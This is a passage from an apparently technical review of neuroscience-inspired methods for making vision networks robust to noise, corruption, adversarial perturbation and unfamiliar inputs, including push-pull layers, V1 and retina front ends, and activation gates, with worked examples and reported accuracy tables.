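A push-pull cell in V1 responds to a pattern, and the same pattern with light and dark swapped inhibits it. Strisciuglio, Lopez-Antequera and Petkov (2019), in *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, imitated this with two filters. The push filter k is an ordinary learned filter. The pull filter has the same weights with their signs flipped, stretched over a larger area. The layer computes

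response = ReLU(k·x) − α × ReLU(−k′·x),

where k′ is the stretched copy of k and α is the strength of the inhibition. Training adjusts only k, so the layer has no more parameters than an ordinary one.

Suppose a push filter covers the two middle pixels in a row of four, with weights (−1, 1), so that it detects a rise in brightness from left to right. Stretching it to twice its width and flipping the signs gives a pull filter of (1, 1, −1, −1), which detects a fall in brightness across all four pixels. With α set to 1, the responses are:

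| Four pixels | Push | Pull | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean edge: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy edge: 0.2, 0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Noise: 0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Noise: 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

A real edge rises in the same direction at both scales, so it activates the push filter but not the pull filter. In noise, a small rise may sit inside a larger fall. Both filters then respond, and their responses cancel. This doesn't always happen, as the last row shows. If the noise is Gaussian and independent in each pixel, this pull filter is active in only a quarter of the cases where the push filter is.

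The two noise patches differ only in the leftmost pixel, which does not affect the push filter's response. Brightening that pixel reduces the unit's output to zero, so the unit is hyperselective in that direction.

The stretching is essential because, with filters of the same size and an α of 1, the response would be the weighted sum k·x, as for a V1 cell with equally strong push and pull. The two ReLUs are also essential. Without them, subtracting the response to the opposite pattern would be the same as adding the response to the pattern itself, so the layer would again be a weighted sum, with weights k + αk′.

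In the example, those combined weights are (−1, −2, 2, 1), which is just a smoother edge detector. It gives 3 for the clean edge, 0 for the first noise patch and 0.6 for the second. As a fraction of its response to the edge, its response to the second patch is half that of the push-pull unit. So some of a push-pull layer's resistance to noise could come from the wider filter rather than from inhibition.

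### Noisy digits and small photographs

Strisciuglio and colleagues replaced the first layer of several networks with a push-pull layer, trained the networks on clean images and tested them on noisy ones. On MNIST, they used four small versions of LeNet-5. Under Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.2, the push-pull layer raised accuracy from 73.9% to 87.2% in one version and from 78.6% to 82.0% in another. Accuracy rose by less than a percentage point in the third version and fell by about a point in the fourth.

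The results on CIFAR-10 were more consistent. In a 28-layer wide residual network, push-pull inhibition raised accuracy under noise with a variance of 0.005 from 48.6% to 63.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 95.9%. All seven networks, ranging from 0.36 million to more than 36 million parameters, gained between 8 and 15 points at this noise level, and the gain did not shrink as the networks grew. On CIFAR-100, accuracy at the same noise level rose from 18.2% to 24.1%, but the push-pull network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at the two highest noise levels.

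Strisciuglio and colleagues also varied the size of the pull filter and the strength of the inhibition. All the push-pull rows in this table have an α of 1.

| First layer of a 16-layer network (accuracy on CIFAR-10, %) | Clean | Variance 0.001 | Variance 0.005 | Variance 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.9 | 81.2 | 40.6 | 11.1 |
| Push-pull, pull filter the same size | 95.8 | 83.4 | 44.1 | 16.9 |
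| Push-pull, pull filter 1.5 times as wide | 95.8 | 85.4 | 52.0 | 14.4 |
| Push-pull, pull filter twice as wide | 95.5 | 85.1 | 55.4 | 20.9 |

The second row serves as an unintended control because its layer is mathematically an ordinary convolution. Its network still scored 2 to 6 points higher than the baseline under these levels of noise, so chance differences between training runs or details of the implementation can shift these accuracies by several points. The 15-point gain from the widest filter at a variance of 0.005 is too large to dismiss this way, but the gains at the lowest and highest noise levels are less certain.

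Widening the pull filter clearly matters, but it introduces both inhibition and a coarser version of the image. Testing a network with the smoother weighted-sum filter would separate the two effects, but the published comparison includes only push-pull layers of different sizes and strengths.

### How much does PushPull-Net add to augmentation?

In *PushPull-Net*, Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024) redesigned the layer and tested it on ImageNet. To make the pull filter, they subtract each weight from the sum of the largest and smallest weights, so (−1, 0, 3) becomes (3, 2, −1). They average the pull response over a small neighbourhood, usually 3 by 3 positions, and then subtract it. They also set the strength of the inhibition through training.

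They report a mean corruption error of 49.95% for a ResNet-50 that combines the layer with PRIME, an augmentation method that applies random mixtures of simple transformations to the training images. This figure is a plain average of the error rates, without the usual division by AlexNet's errors, so it isn't comparable with the standard score of 76.7 for ResNet-50. The table shows the contributions of the layer and PRIME separately.

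| Training method | Error of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C (%) | Error with push-pull (%) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added augmentation | 66.70 | 64.50 | 2.20 |
| AugMix | 61.21 | 59.00 | 2.21 |
| AutoAugment | 62.98 | 60.41 | 2.57 |
| PRIME | 52.23 | 49.95 | 2.28 |

PRIME alone lowers the error by 14.5 points, and adding the push-pull layer lowers it by another 2.3, so about 86% of the improvement behind the headline figure comes from augmentation. But the layer's small benefit is about the same with every training method, whereas AugMix eliminated the average benefit of the tilted exponential layer on CIFAR-10. The push-pull layer therefore seems to do something that these augmentations don't.

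On ImageNet, the inhibition layer helped mainly with pixelation and elastic distortion, and little with noise. In the ResNet-50 without added augmentation, it cut errors by 19% on pixelated images and 9% on elastically distorted ones, which together account for more than half of the average gain. Errors under the three kinds of noise fell by only 1% to 2%, and errors in fog rose by 2%. A smaller ResNet-18 showed the same pattern more strongly, with 33% fewer errors on pixelated images but 9% more in fog and 8% more on brightened images. But on CIFAR-10, the layer cut a ResNet-50's errors under Gaussian noise by 12%, while errors on images with altered contrast rose by 9%.

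Bennabhaktula and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the filter affects different levels of detail. They analyse the layer without its ReLUs, which makes it a weighted sum. This sum favours a middle range of detail when inhibition is weak, but passes mainly coarse structure, as a blur does, when inhibition is strong. Fog and changes in brightness affect coarse structure, so removing fine detail is unlikely to help with them.

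The comparison with actual blurring supports this reading. One established method blurs a network's activity before the nonlinearity wherever the network reduces its resolution. It lowered the error on ImageNet-C to 62.6%, about 2 points below the push-pull layer's, and cut errors under noise by 10% or 11%. Adding a push-pull layer to this network lowered the error only to 62.1% and reduced accuracy on clean images somewhat. However, the blurring method changes many layers, while push-pull changes just one. A later version of the original push-pull layer, which the team retrained for comparison, had an error of 66.5%, almost no better than an ordinary ResNet-50.

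When the strength of the inhibition was learned, most of the values were also close to zero, which leaves an ordinary rectified filter. Forcing the inhibition to be stronger made the networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 without inhibition had a clean error of 20.7%. With learned inhibition, the clean error was 20.8%, and errors on corrupted images fell to 96% of the baseline's. With fixed inhibition, averaged over strengths from 0.5 to 6, errors on corrupted images fell to 93% of the baseline's, but the clean error rose to 25.1%.

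### A fixed rule based on neighbouring activity

In both push-pull designs, the inhibition depends on the filter's own weights. ConwayNet, which Cohen and Gilmore published in November 2026, instead uses its fixed Game of Life rule. With activity scaled to run from 0 (off) to 1 (on), a "birth" gate and a "survival" gate open according to the average over the eight neighbouring positions in the layer's input. A unit whose own activation is z then outputs

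(1 − z) × birth + z × survival.

Some of the networks also rescale the result so that the signal doesn't fade from layer to layer. Without that rescaling, the outputs are:

| Average activity of the neighbours | Output if the unit is off | Output if the unit is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 3/8 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| 5/8 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A single white pixel of noise on a black background has only black neighbours, so the unit at that position can output at most 0.01, whatever its weights are. The positions around it each have one active neighbour out of eight, which limits their output to about 0.06. The rule therefore removes isolated specks, but a pen stroke can keep the gates open because its active pixels are side by side.

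Cohen and Gilmore compared each network with an otherwise identical one that lacked the rule. The gains below are averages over Gaussian, shot and impulse noise at the five standard severities. They tested the networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits).

| Network | Images | Gain under noise (points) | Change in clean accuracy |
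|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two layers | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST | 4.6 to 5.2 | Matched by design |
| Fully connected, two layers | EMNIST | 0.1 | Matched by design |
| Small convolutional | The same four collections | 14.7 to 32.8 | Loss of about 1 to 4 points |
| Wide residual | CIFAR-10 | 6.3 | Gain of 0.8 points |
| Graph convolutional | MNIST | 17.2 | Loss of about 2 points |

The small convolutional network gained the most, probably because its first rule acts directly on the image. In the wide residual network, the rule acts on the output of a learned layer instead. That network was trained with AugMix augmentation both with and without the rule, so its gain is beyond what AugMix alone provided.

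The benefit depends heavily on the type of noise. On the public MNIST-C test images, the rule doubled the convolutional network's accuracy under impulse noise, from 41.7% to 83.5%. Under shot noise, accuracy was 85.0% with or without it. Impulse noise scatters white specks over the black background, while shot noise leaves black areas black, so there are no specks to remove. The graph network, which passes information between neighbouring pixels, became less accurate under shot noise. The two-layer fully connected network lost 10 to 17 points when the researchers blended images with uniform noise, which also reduces contrast. They did not test blur or weather.

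The comparison for fully connected networks also depends on when training stops. The researchers stopped both networks at the same clean accuracy, which the ordinary one reaches sooner. In a separate run on MNIST, noise lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 13 points after 10 passes through the data, but by only 4.5 after 500. Networks with the rule became more vulnerable to noise with more training. By 200 to 500 passes, the ordinary network lost less accuracy to noise than they did on three of the four collections. When a deeper fully connected network was trained for equally long with and without the rule, its accuracy on noisy digits was 85.2% with the rule and 97.1% without it.

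### Would a blur do as well?

To find out which part of the rule matters, Cohen and Gilmore replaced it with simpler operations in their convolutional network. The input blur mixes each unit's output with the average input activity around it. The output blur mixes each unit's output with the average output of neighbouring units. The centre-surround filter, a published design, subtracts the surrounding output from the output at the centre.

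| Operation in the convolutional network (accuracy on MNIST, %) | Clean | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 76.4 |
| Birth and survival rule | 98.6 | 91.7 |
| Input blur, 90% of the mixture | 98.8 | 87.2 |
| Input blur, 95% of the mixture | 97.9 | 90.9 |
| Output blur, 95% of the mixture | 99.2 | 83.4 |
| Centre-surround filter | 99.1 | 86.7 |

The weaker input blur recovers about 70% of the birth and survival rule's gain under noise and has slightly higher clean accuracy than the rule. The stronger blur recovers nearly all of the gain but loses 0.7 points of clean accuracy. Both blurs take a fixed average, so neither suppresses anything in response to a mismatch. The rule may give a slightly better balance of clean and noisy accuracy, but a local average of the input explains most of its gain under noise.

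Cohen and Gilmore reach much the same conclusion, attributing the noise resilience to the use of the layer's input. They argue that the specific rule matters for other properties, such as making the network's decisions depend more on the digit than on the background. Cohen owns the pending patent on the method.

The centre-surround filter recovers about two-thirds of the gain, although it is only a weighted sum. The ordinary network in this test evidently did not learn an equally effective filter from clean digits.

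### Putting a model of V1 in front of the network

VOneNet, which Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues introduced in 2020, copies far more of the biology. Its front end, the VOneBlock, has fixed Gabor filters, which look like small patches of stripes that fade towards the edges. Half of its 512 channels are simple cells, which rectify a filter's output. The other half are complex cells, which combine filters with shifted stripes, so they respond to a striped pattern wherever its light and dark bands fall. The block then adds random variation like that in real neurons, and a small learned layer passes the result to a standard network.

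None of these steps lets one cell inhibit another or divides a response by its neighbours' activity, so if VOneNet is more robust than an ordinary network, the advantage must come from the filters, the two cell types or the randomness.

Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, removed the randomness and tested the filters. They built one front end whose filters follow the mix of sizes and stripe widths measured in monkeys, and another with sizes and stripe widths drawn uniformly from the same ranges. They trained four networks of each kind on Tiny ImageNet, with ResNet-18 behind the front end.

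| Front end (accuracy, %) | Clean | Average over 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 22.1 |
| Gabor filters, uniform mix | 55.7 | 21.8 |
| Gabor filters, monkey mix | 56.6 | 23.9 |

The monkey mix raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.7 points. The uniform version did no better than the plain network, so Gabor filters and V1-like cell types were not enough on their own. The gain didn't need added randomness, though the experiment can't show how much adding it would have contributed.

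The two front ends differ most in fine-detail filters with very few stripes, which respond strongly and are almost absent from the monkey mix. A Gabor filter with few stripes is broadly tuned, so it also responds to patterns that differ from its preferred one. Leaving such filters out could make the front end more selective in the ordinary sense, through its weights, without curving any iso-response surfaces. Barbulescu and colleagues reject the simpler explanation that the monkey mix just blurs the image, because both front ends contain similar numbers of fine-detail filters.

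The monkey mix improved accuracy over the plain ResNet-18 most on images with JPEG compression (5.1 points), shot noise (4.6) and snow (4.1). It made almost no difference on blurred images, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on images with altered contrast and by 1.3 on pixelated ones. On ImageNet, the push-pull layer helped most with pixelation, so front ends modelled on the same brain area can evidently have quite different strengths.

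### Adding the retina

Before a signal reaches V1, it passes through the retina and a relay in the middle of the brain. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) models these stages with another fixed front end, the RetinaBlock.

The block first subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding area from each pixel and divides the difference by that average. A pixel of 0.6 in an area that averages 0.4 becomes 0.5. If the light dims by half, the values become 0.3 and 0.2, and the result is still 0.5. The block then applies centre-surround filters. Three of its four channels compare colours and one responds to overall brightness. In the brightness channel, a final step, a form of divisive normalisation, divides by the local contrast.

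Piper and colleagues tested this block and the VOneBlock separately and together, again on Tiny ImageNet and without added randomness. Each table cell shows clean accuracy, then average accuracy over 15 corruptions.

| Front end (accuracy, %) | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 / 22.0 | 45.1 / 16.8 |
| V1 model | 57.4 / 24.3 | 43.1 / 17.3 |
| Retina model | 57.6 / 24.7 | 43.7 / 19.1 |
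| Retina and V1 models | 55.7 / 26.0 | 43.6 / 20.4 |

The retina model helped both networks. The V1 model helped ResNet-18 but did little for VGG16. Combining the two models gave each network its highest accuracy on corrupted images, so they probably remove partly different disturbances. Average accuracy improved on noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. Still, corruption lowered the best ResNet-18's accuracy by almost 30 points, compared with 36 for the plain one.

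Piper and colleagues did not test the steps of their retina model separately, so it is unclear which one is responsible for its robustness. The model includes a push-pull arrangement, in which cells that respond to light oppose cells that respond to dark. But the opposing filters are exact mirror images of the same size, so their rectified responses combine into an ordinary weighted sum, and the researchers left the rectification out to save computation. The only nonlinear steps left are the two divisions. They are good candidates because a fixed weighted sum can't cancel a change in lighting the way division can, but an ablation would have to confirm this.

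These two studies also can't show whether the gains would hold with stronger augmentation or larger images, because the training images had only small changes in size, position and angle, and were 64 by 64 pixels.

### Contrast instead of brightness

A simpler model of the retina has helped networks with a harder task. Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, trained networks to label every pixel in daytime street scenes, then tested them at night and in bad weather. Their method changes the images before they enter the network:

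1. It converts the colours to overall brightness or to opposing pairs such as red against green, or leaves them as they are.
2. It blurs the image five times in succession and subtracts the average of the five blurred copies from the original.
3. It can then set the weakest values to zero.

After the second step, a pixel of 0.8 whose blurred copies average 0.5 becomes 0.3. Adding 0.1 to the whole image leaves this value at 0.3, so the method removes uniform brightening. Halving the brightness of the whole image reduces the value to 0.15, because the method, unlike the RetinaBlock, doesn't divide by local brightness.

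Stracke and colleagues tested five network designs, including one with a very large backbone. They report that all three colour versions performed better than normal images at night and about equally well by day. Even the version that kept the original colours brought an improvement, so the contrast step must account for at least part of the gain.

The improvement also appeared without the method's final step, which sets some values to zero. Without that step, the procedure is a weighted sum of the input pixels. A network's first layer could in principle learn the same subtraction, but training on daytime images may not lead it to do so. The night-time gain is therefore good evidence that removing local average brightness helps, but it doesn't depend on units that suppress poor matches.

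Setting weak values to zero might instead reduce how much data a camera needs to transmit. Networks trained on the full contrast images stayed about as accurate when the researchers removed up to 70% of the values at test time, so the camera could send only the remaining values.

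## Can gates shut out unreliable activity inside a network?

A gate acts after a network computes its weighted sums, and passes, weakens or blocks each result. The current task opens the gates in the dendritic model from neuroscience, but in most of the designs below the activity itself opens them, so the designer has to decide which activity to treat as unreliable. Some designers have blocked small responses, and others have capped large ones.

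### Blocking small responses

The simplest gate raises the ReLU's threshold from zero to a number κ. With z for the weighted sum, the output is

z if z > κ, and 0 otherwise.

In *JumpReLU*, Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) put this function into networks already trained with ordinary ReLUs. They did not retrain the networks and only had to choose κ. Cekic and colleagues later combined the same function with divisive normalisation.

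The gate removes some disturbances and enlarges others. In this example, κ is 0.07 and an attack adds 0.03 to each response.

| Response before the attack | Change after a ReLU | Change after a JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The gate helps only if few responses lie just below the threshold, and an attacker can aim for those that do.

The table below gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after the change, under a projected gradient descent attack with full knowledge of the network.

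| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, ordinary training | 89.46 → 87.52 | 6.38 → 18.56 |
| Wide residual, ordinary training | 94.31 → 92.58 | 0.37 → 0.95 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 87.93 → 86.19 | 51.88 → 56.70 |
| Wide residual, adversarial training | 93.72 → 93.01 | 60.43 → 67.89 |

The gate barely helped the wide residual network with ordinary training, but it added 7 points to the adversarially trained one. The attack was weak, with only seven steps and a limit of 0.01 per pixel, about a third of the common 8/255.

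Erichson and colleagues also measured how much an attack had to change an image to fool the adversarially trained wide residual network. With an attack called Deep Fool, the gate raised the required change from 6.4% to 44.4% of the image's size. With a stronger attack, the required change rose only from 4.8% to 6.1%. Most of the apparent sevenfold gain therefore came from Deep Fool's failure to find smaller changes that worked.

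### Blocking small deviations from the average

A response can also be uninformative because it is close to its usual value. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel over the training images. Their gate then replaces a response a with

μ if |a − μ| ≤ α × σ, and a otherwise,

where α is a single number for the whole network. They reasoned that values near the mean are so common that they carry little information, while an attacker can still exploit small changes there.

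The gate goes before every nonlinearity in a network that has already had adversarial training. It needs one pass through the training images to collect the averages, but no retraining. The researchers tested it with AutoAttack on some of the most robust networks then available.

| Data and network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual | 93.68 → 93.63 | 73.71 → 75.28 |
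| CIFAR-100, wide residual | 75.22 → 75.17 | 42.67 → 44.78 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L (a transformer) | 78.92 → 78.86 | 59.56 → 62.12 |

The gains are small, but the gate barely lowers accuracy on clean images. The gains also depend on adversarial training. In a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, the gate raised accuracy from 49.1% to 52.1% when each pixel could change by up to 1/255, but at 4/255 accuracy was practically zero with or without the gate.

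Inside the blocked range, the output doesn't change with the input, so the gradient is zero and an attacker can't use it. Amini and colleagues checked for this gradient masking in two ways, using an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left the network 57.4% accurate without the gate and 60.3% accurate with it. They also designed an attack that avoids changes the gate would block, which left the gated network 53.6% accurate. Under a standard attack, accuracy was 53.9% with the gate and 51.6% without it. Some of the gain therefore seems real, although an attack that replaced the gate's zero slope with a more useful one would be a harder test.

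The researchers conclude that centring the blocked range on each channel's mean is important for keeping clean accuracy high. A range of the same width centred on zero did cost more clean accuracy, but it also gave more robustness. Comparing settings with similar clean accuracy removes the apparent advantage of the mean:

| Centre of the blocked range | α | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
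|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 84.59 | 49.12 |
| Channel mean | 0.35 | 83.51 | 51.36 |
| Zero | 0.25 | 83.55 | 51.58 |
| Channel mean | 0.40 | 82.85 | 51.25 |
| Zero | 0.30 | 82.81 | 52.08 |

So the benefit seems to come from ignoring small variations somewhere in the range, not necessarily near the mean.

Filtering the image can achieve much the same result without gates. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added random noise to each image and then smoothed it with a filter that preserves edges. Their best adversarially trained network reached 74.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 73.0% under a version designed for defences that use randomness. Its clean accuracy was 90.1%, lower than the best gated network's.

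### Capping large responses

Unfamiliar images cause a different problem. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, examined the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose outputs feed directly into the class scores. For familiar images, the average response was about the same in every unit. For unfamiliar ones, it varied much more, and a few units had very high averages. Such peaks can raise a class score enough to make the network confident. Their gate caps every response:

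min(a, c).

They set c so that 90% of responses to familiar images fall below it, and did not retrain the network. Their confidence score was the energy score, log(sum of exp(class score)), which is high when at least one class score is high.

On four collections of unfamiliar images, the cap raised AUROC from 86.2% to 93.0%. With the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images, the cap lowered the false positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images accepted by mistake, from 58.4% to 31.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a user can avoid this loss by classifying accepted images with the uncapped responses.

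The cap has to be fairly high. When Sun and colleagues set it so low that only 65% of responses to familiar inputs fell below it, the false positive rate rose to 74.6%, which was worse than with no cap.

### Removing small responses and boosting the rest

A year later, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did nearly the opposite for the same purpose. Their method, ASH, sets most of the responses in a late layer to zero and keeps only the strongest. The version called ASH-S then scales up the survivors, so that each response a becomes

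a × exp(Q ÷ Qₚ) if it is among the strongest, and 0 otherwise,

where Q is the sum of all the responses and Qₚ is the sum of those that survive. ASH also needs no retraining, and it barely affected clean accuracy. On the ResNet-50 test that Sun and colleagues used, ASH-S removed 90% of the responses and lowered the false positive rate to 22.8%, compared with 31.4% for ReAct. Removing small responses without any scaling was much less effective, at 50.3%.

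*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) attributes ASH's success to its scaling and concludes that removing responses is harmful. It proposes SCALE, which instead multiplies every response by the same factor, exp(Q ÷ Qₚ).

Boosting strong responses can have a similar effect to capping them. Suppose three units feed into a class score with weights of 1. A familiar image produces responses of (0.8, 0.9, 0.7) and an unfamiliar one produces (0.1, 0.2, 4). ReAct caps responses at 1, and ASH keeps only the strongest.

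| Gate | Score for the familiar image | Score for the unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| ReAct | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| ASH, removal only | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| ASH-S | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| SCALE | 34.5 | 12.6 |

The scaling factor is 14.4 for the familiar image, whose activity is spread over several units, but only 2.9 for the unfamiliar image, whose activity is nearly all in one unit. Scaling and capping therefore both favour images that activate many units moderately over images that activate a few units strongly.

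The example exaggerates the harm from removal, since Djurisic and colleagues found that removal alone still did better than no gate. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a condition required by the theory behind SCALE and found that the condition did not hold in three of four standard setups. In those three, removing responses separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than scaling did over a wide range of cutoffs. Which rule works better therefore depends on the network and the data.

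### Why do some gates block what others let through?

The table applies three of the gates to the same four responses, with κ = 0.1 for JumpReLU, a blocked range of 0.75 to 1.25 for MeanSparse and a cap of 1.5 for ReAct.

| Gate | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4 |
| MeanSparse | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| ReAct | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The difference is partly due to the threats that the gates address. An adversarial attack can change each pixel only slightly, so its first effects in the network are also slight, and a gate that doesn't respond to small variations can remove some of them before they grow. Amini and colleagues found that gates in the early layers of a ResNet-18 improved robustness the most. Unfamiliar images can differ from familiar ones by any amount. Sun and colleagues found that capping worked best in the penultimate layer, because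 early layers respond to edges and textures that both kinds of image share.

An earlier defence against attacks, which capped the ReLU, performed poorly in preliminary tests by Erichson and colleagues.

None of these three gates measures how well an input fits a unit's pattern, because each acts only on the unit's weighted sum, which can be the same for a perfect match and a very bad one. JumpReLU can block the response to a faint input that fits the pattern while passing the response to a bright input that doesn't. ReAct reduces a strong response whether or not the input fits. MeanSparse can strengthen the response to a poor match, for example by raising it from 0.9 to 1. All three are pointwise nonlinearities, so they leave the unit's iso-response surfaces flat.

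ASH is different because whether it keeps a unit's response depends on the other units' responses. This is a form of competition, but ASH applies it only in one late layer, and the network was not trained with it.

### Gates in transformers

Transformers divide an image into patches and learn how much information each patch should take from the others. Swin-L, the network that MeanSparse improved on ImageNet, is a transformer. Gates for detecting unfamiliar images have been less reliable in transformers. Guglielmo and Masana compared these gates on a ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet.

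| Gate (AUROC, %) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 72.4 |
| ReAct | 87.2 | 79.1 |
| ASH, removal only | 85.4 | 22.3 |
| ASH-S | 89.7 | 22.7 |
| SCALE | 90.4 | 68.6 |
| Ranked Activation Shift | 86.6 | 81.5 |

An AUROC of 22% is far worse than guessing. The penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 ends in a ReLU, so its responses can't be negative. ViT-B/16 has no such step, so its responses can be. If they are (3, −1, −1.5) and only the largest is kept, Q is 0.5 and Qₚ is 3. The scaling factor is then 1.2, whereas it is at least 2.7 when all the responses are positive. Removal alone fails just as badly, probably because it deletes the negative responses, which are also evidence. A cap doesn't change them, which may be why ReAct still helps.

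Guglielmo and Masana's Ranked Activation Shift keeps the order of the responses but replaces their values. The strongest response becomes the average strongest response for familiar images, the second strongest becomes the average second strongest, and so on. If those averages are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the responses to an unfamiliar image (0.1, 0.2, 4) become (0.7, 0.8, 0.9). The method needs no retraining and has no settings to tune.

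After this step, every image has the same set of values, so the response vector always has the same length. A class score can then differ between images only because the responses reaching the final layer align better or worse with that class's weights, not because they are stronger overall. The method raises some responses and lowers others, and Guglielmo and Masana report that each change independently improves detection, so suppression is only part of the reason it works. The method did worse than SCALE on ResNet-50 but had the highest AUROC on ViT-B/16.

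### Suppressing whole channels

A network can also switch off or weaken every output of a filter at once. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (2021) reports that attacked images activate a network's channels more evenly than clean images do, including channels that contribute little to recognising the correct class. Its remedy is to train an extra classifier inside the network and multiply

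channel output × the extra classifier's weight for that channel and class.

The class is the correct label during training and the extra classifier's prediction in use. Unlike the gates above, this one has to be trained with the network. An attack that fools the extra classifier will also make the gate strengthen the channels for the wrong class.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, looked for unreliable filters by comparing their outputs for clean and corrupted images. They measured a filter's sensitivity as

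(size of the change in the filter's output) ÷ (size of the change in the image).

Researchers switched off either the more sensitive or the less sensitive half of the first-stage filters in a trained ResNet-18, then retrained only a final layer on clean images. Corruption reduced accuracy less when the less sensitive filters remained.

Their method uses this idea early in training and adds no gate to the finished network. After each of the first few passes through the training data, it scores the first-stage filters by how similar their outputs are for clean and corrupted images. It then keeps the more stable half of the best-scoring set. It replaces the other half with altered copies of the stable filters, made by shuffling their input channels and flipping or transposing them. Normal training then continues.

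For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this lowered the mean corruption error from 76.7 to 72.4 and clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%. With AugMix, the error fell from 72.8 to 68.1, so the benefit adds to that of augmentation. Better overall classification can't explain the lower corruption error, because clean accuracy fell in both cases.

The results were less impressive for small vision transformers on a 100-class version of ImageNet. ViT-Tiny's clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 86.3%, but its corruption error fell only from 76.2 to 76.1. Averaged over four sets of corrupted images, the error fell by 1 point for ViT-Tiny, compared with 2.8 points for the ResNet-50 in a similar test on ImageNet.

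This method chooses among filters but doesn't make each filter selective in what it responds to. A filter that blurs the image would score well because noise barely affects its output, yet it might respond to almost anything. Yang and colleagues describe their score as balancing stability against the ability to tell classes apart, but the second part of the formula depends only on how far training has progressed. It favours later versions of the filters without measuring what they can distinguish.

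### Gates in spiking networks

Spiking networks communicate through brief pulses, as real neurons do. A standard spiking neuron adds its inputs to a stored voltage, which leaks away at a fixed rate, and it fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. Bai, Wang and Yu (2025), in *A Brain-Inspired Gating Mechanism Unlocks Robust Computation in Spiking Neural Networks*, made the leak depend on the input. With D for the list of recent inputs, V for the voltage and g for the fixed leak, the voltage changes at the rate

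W·D − (g + C·D) × V,

where W and C are both learned. If the input is steady and the neuron doesn't fire, the voltage settles at W·D ÷ (g + C·D).

This gate can make a neuron selective. If W is (1, 0), C is (0, 1) and g is 1, the input (1, 0) gives a voltage of 1, while (1, 1) gives only 0.5 because the second input increases the leak. A standard neuron would give 1 for both. But training doesn't have to put the leak on inputs that don't match. In Bai and colleagues' mathematical analysis, noise cancels best when W and C are positively correlated, so the inputs that excite the neuron also make it leak more. This controls gain and could reduce noise without making the neuron more selective.

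The researchers trained networks from scratch on clean recordings of spoken digits, then tested them with random spikes added or deleted.

| Feedforward network (accuracy, %) | Clean | Spikes added | Spikes deleted | Both | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed leak | 97.0 | 46.8 | 93.7 | 44.2 | 15.4 |
| Gated leak | 98.6 | 95.3 | 93.7 | 78.1 | 86.8 |

The gate almost eliminated the damage from added spikes but gave no advantage when spikes were deleted. This fits the mechanism, since a larger leak can drain excess activity but can't restore deleted spikes. The gated neuron has two learned weights per input instead of one, so a fair test would compare it with a larger standard network.

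The adversarial result is much less reliable. The attack took four steps of 0.01 each but capped the total change at 0.003, so every step overshot the limit and the attack could not refine its search. In a recurrent version of the fixed-leak network, which feeds its activity back into itself, accuracy was 61.8% under this attack but 26.6% under the one-step attack. An iterated attack should do at least as much damage as a single step, so the gated network's 86.8% accuracy probably overstates how well it would resist a properly tuned attack.

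## Does the measured robustness survive stronger attacks?

When an attack fails to fool a network, either no harmful change exists within the size limit or the attack missed one. Most attacks search by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image increases the network's error fastest. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes this direction useless without removing the harmful changes. It can inflate any result on adversarial robustness, but it can't explain the gains on noise, blur or weather, because nobody used gradients to choose those images.

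### How flat and jagged responses mislead an attack

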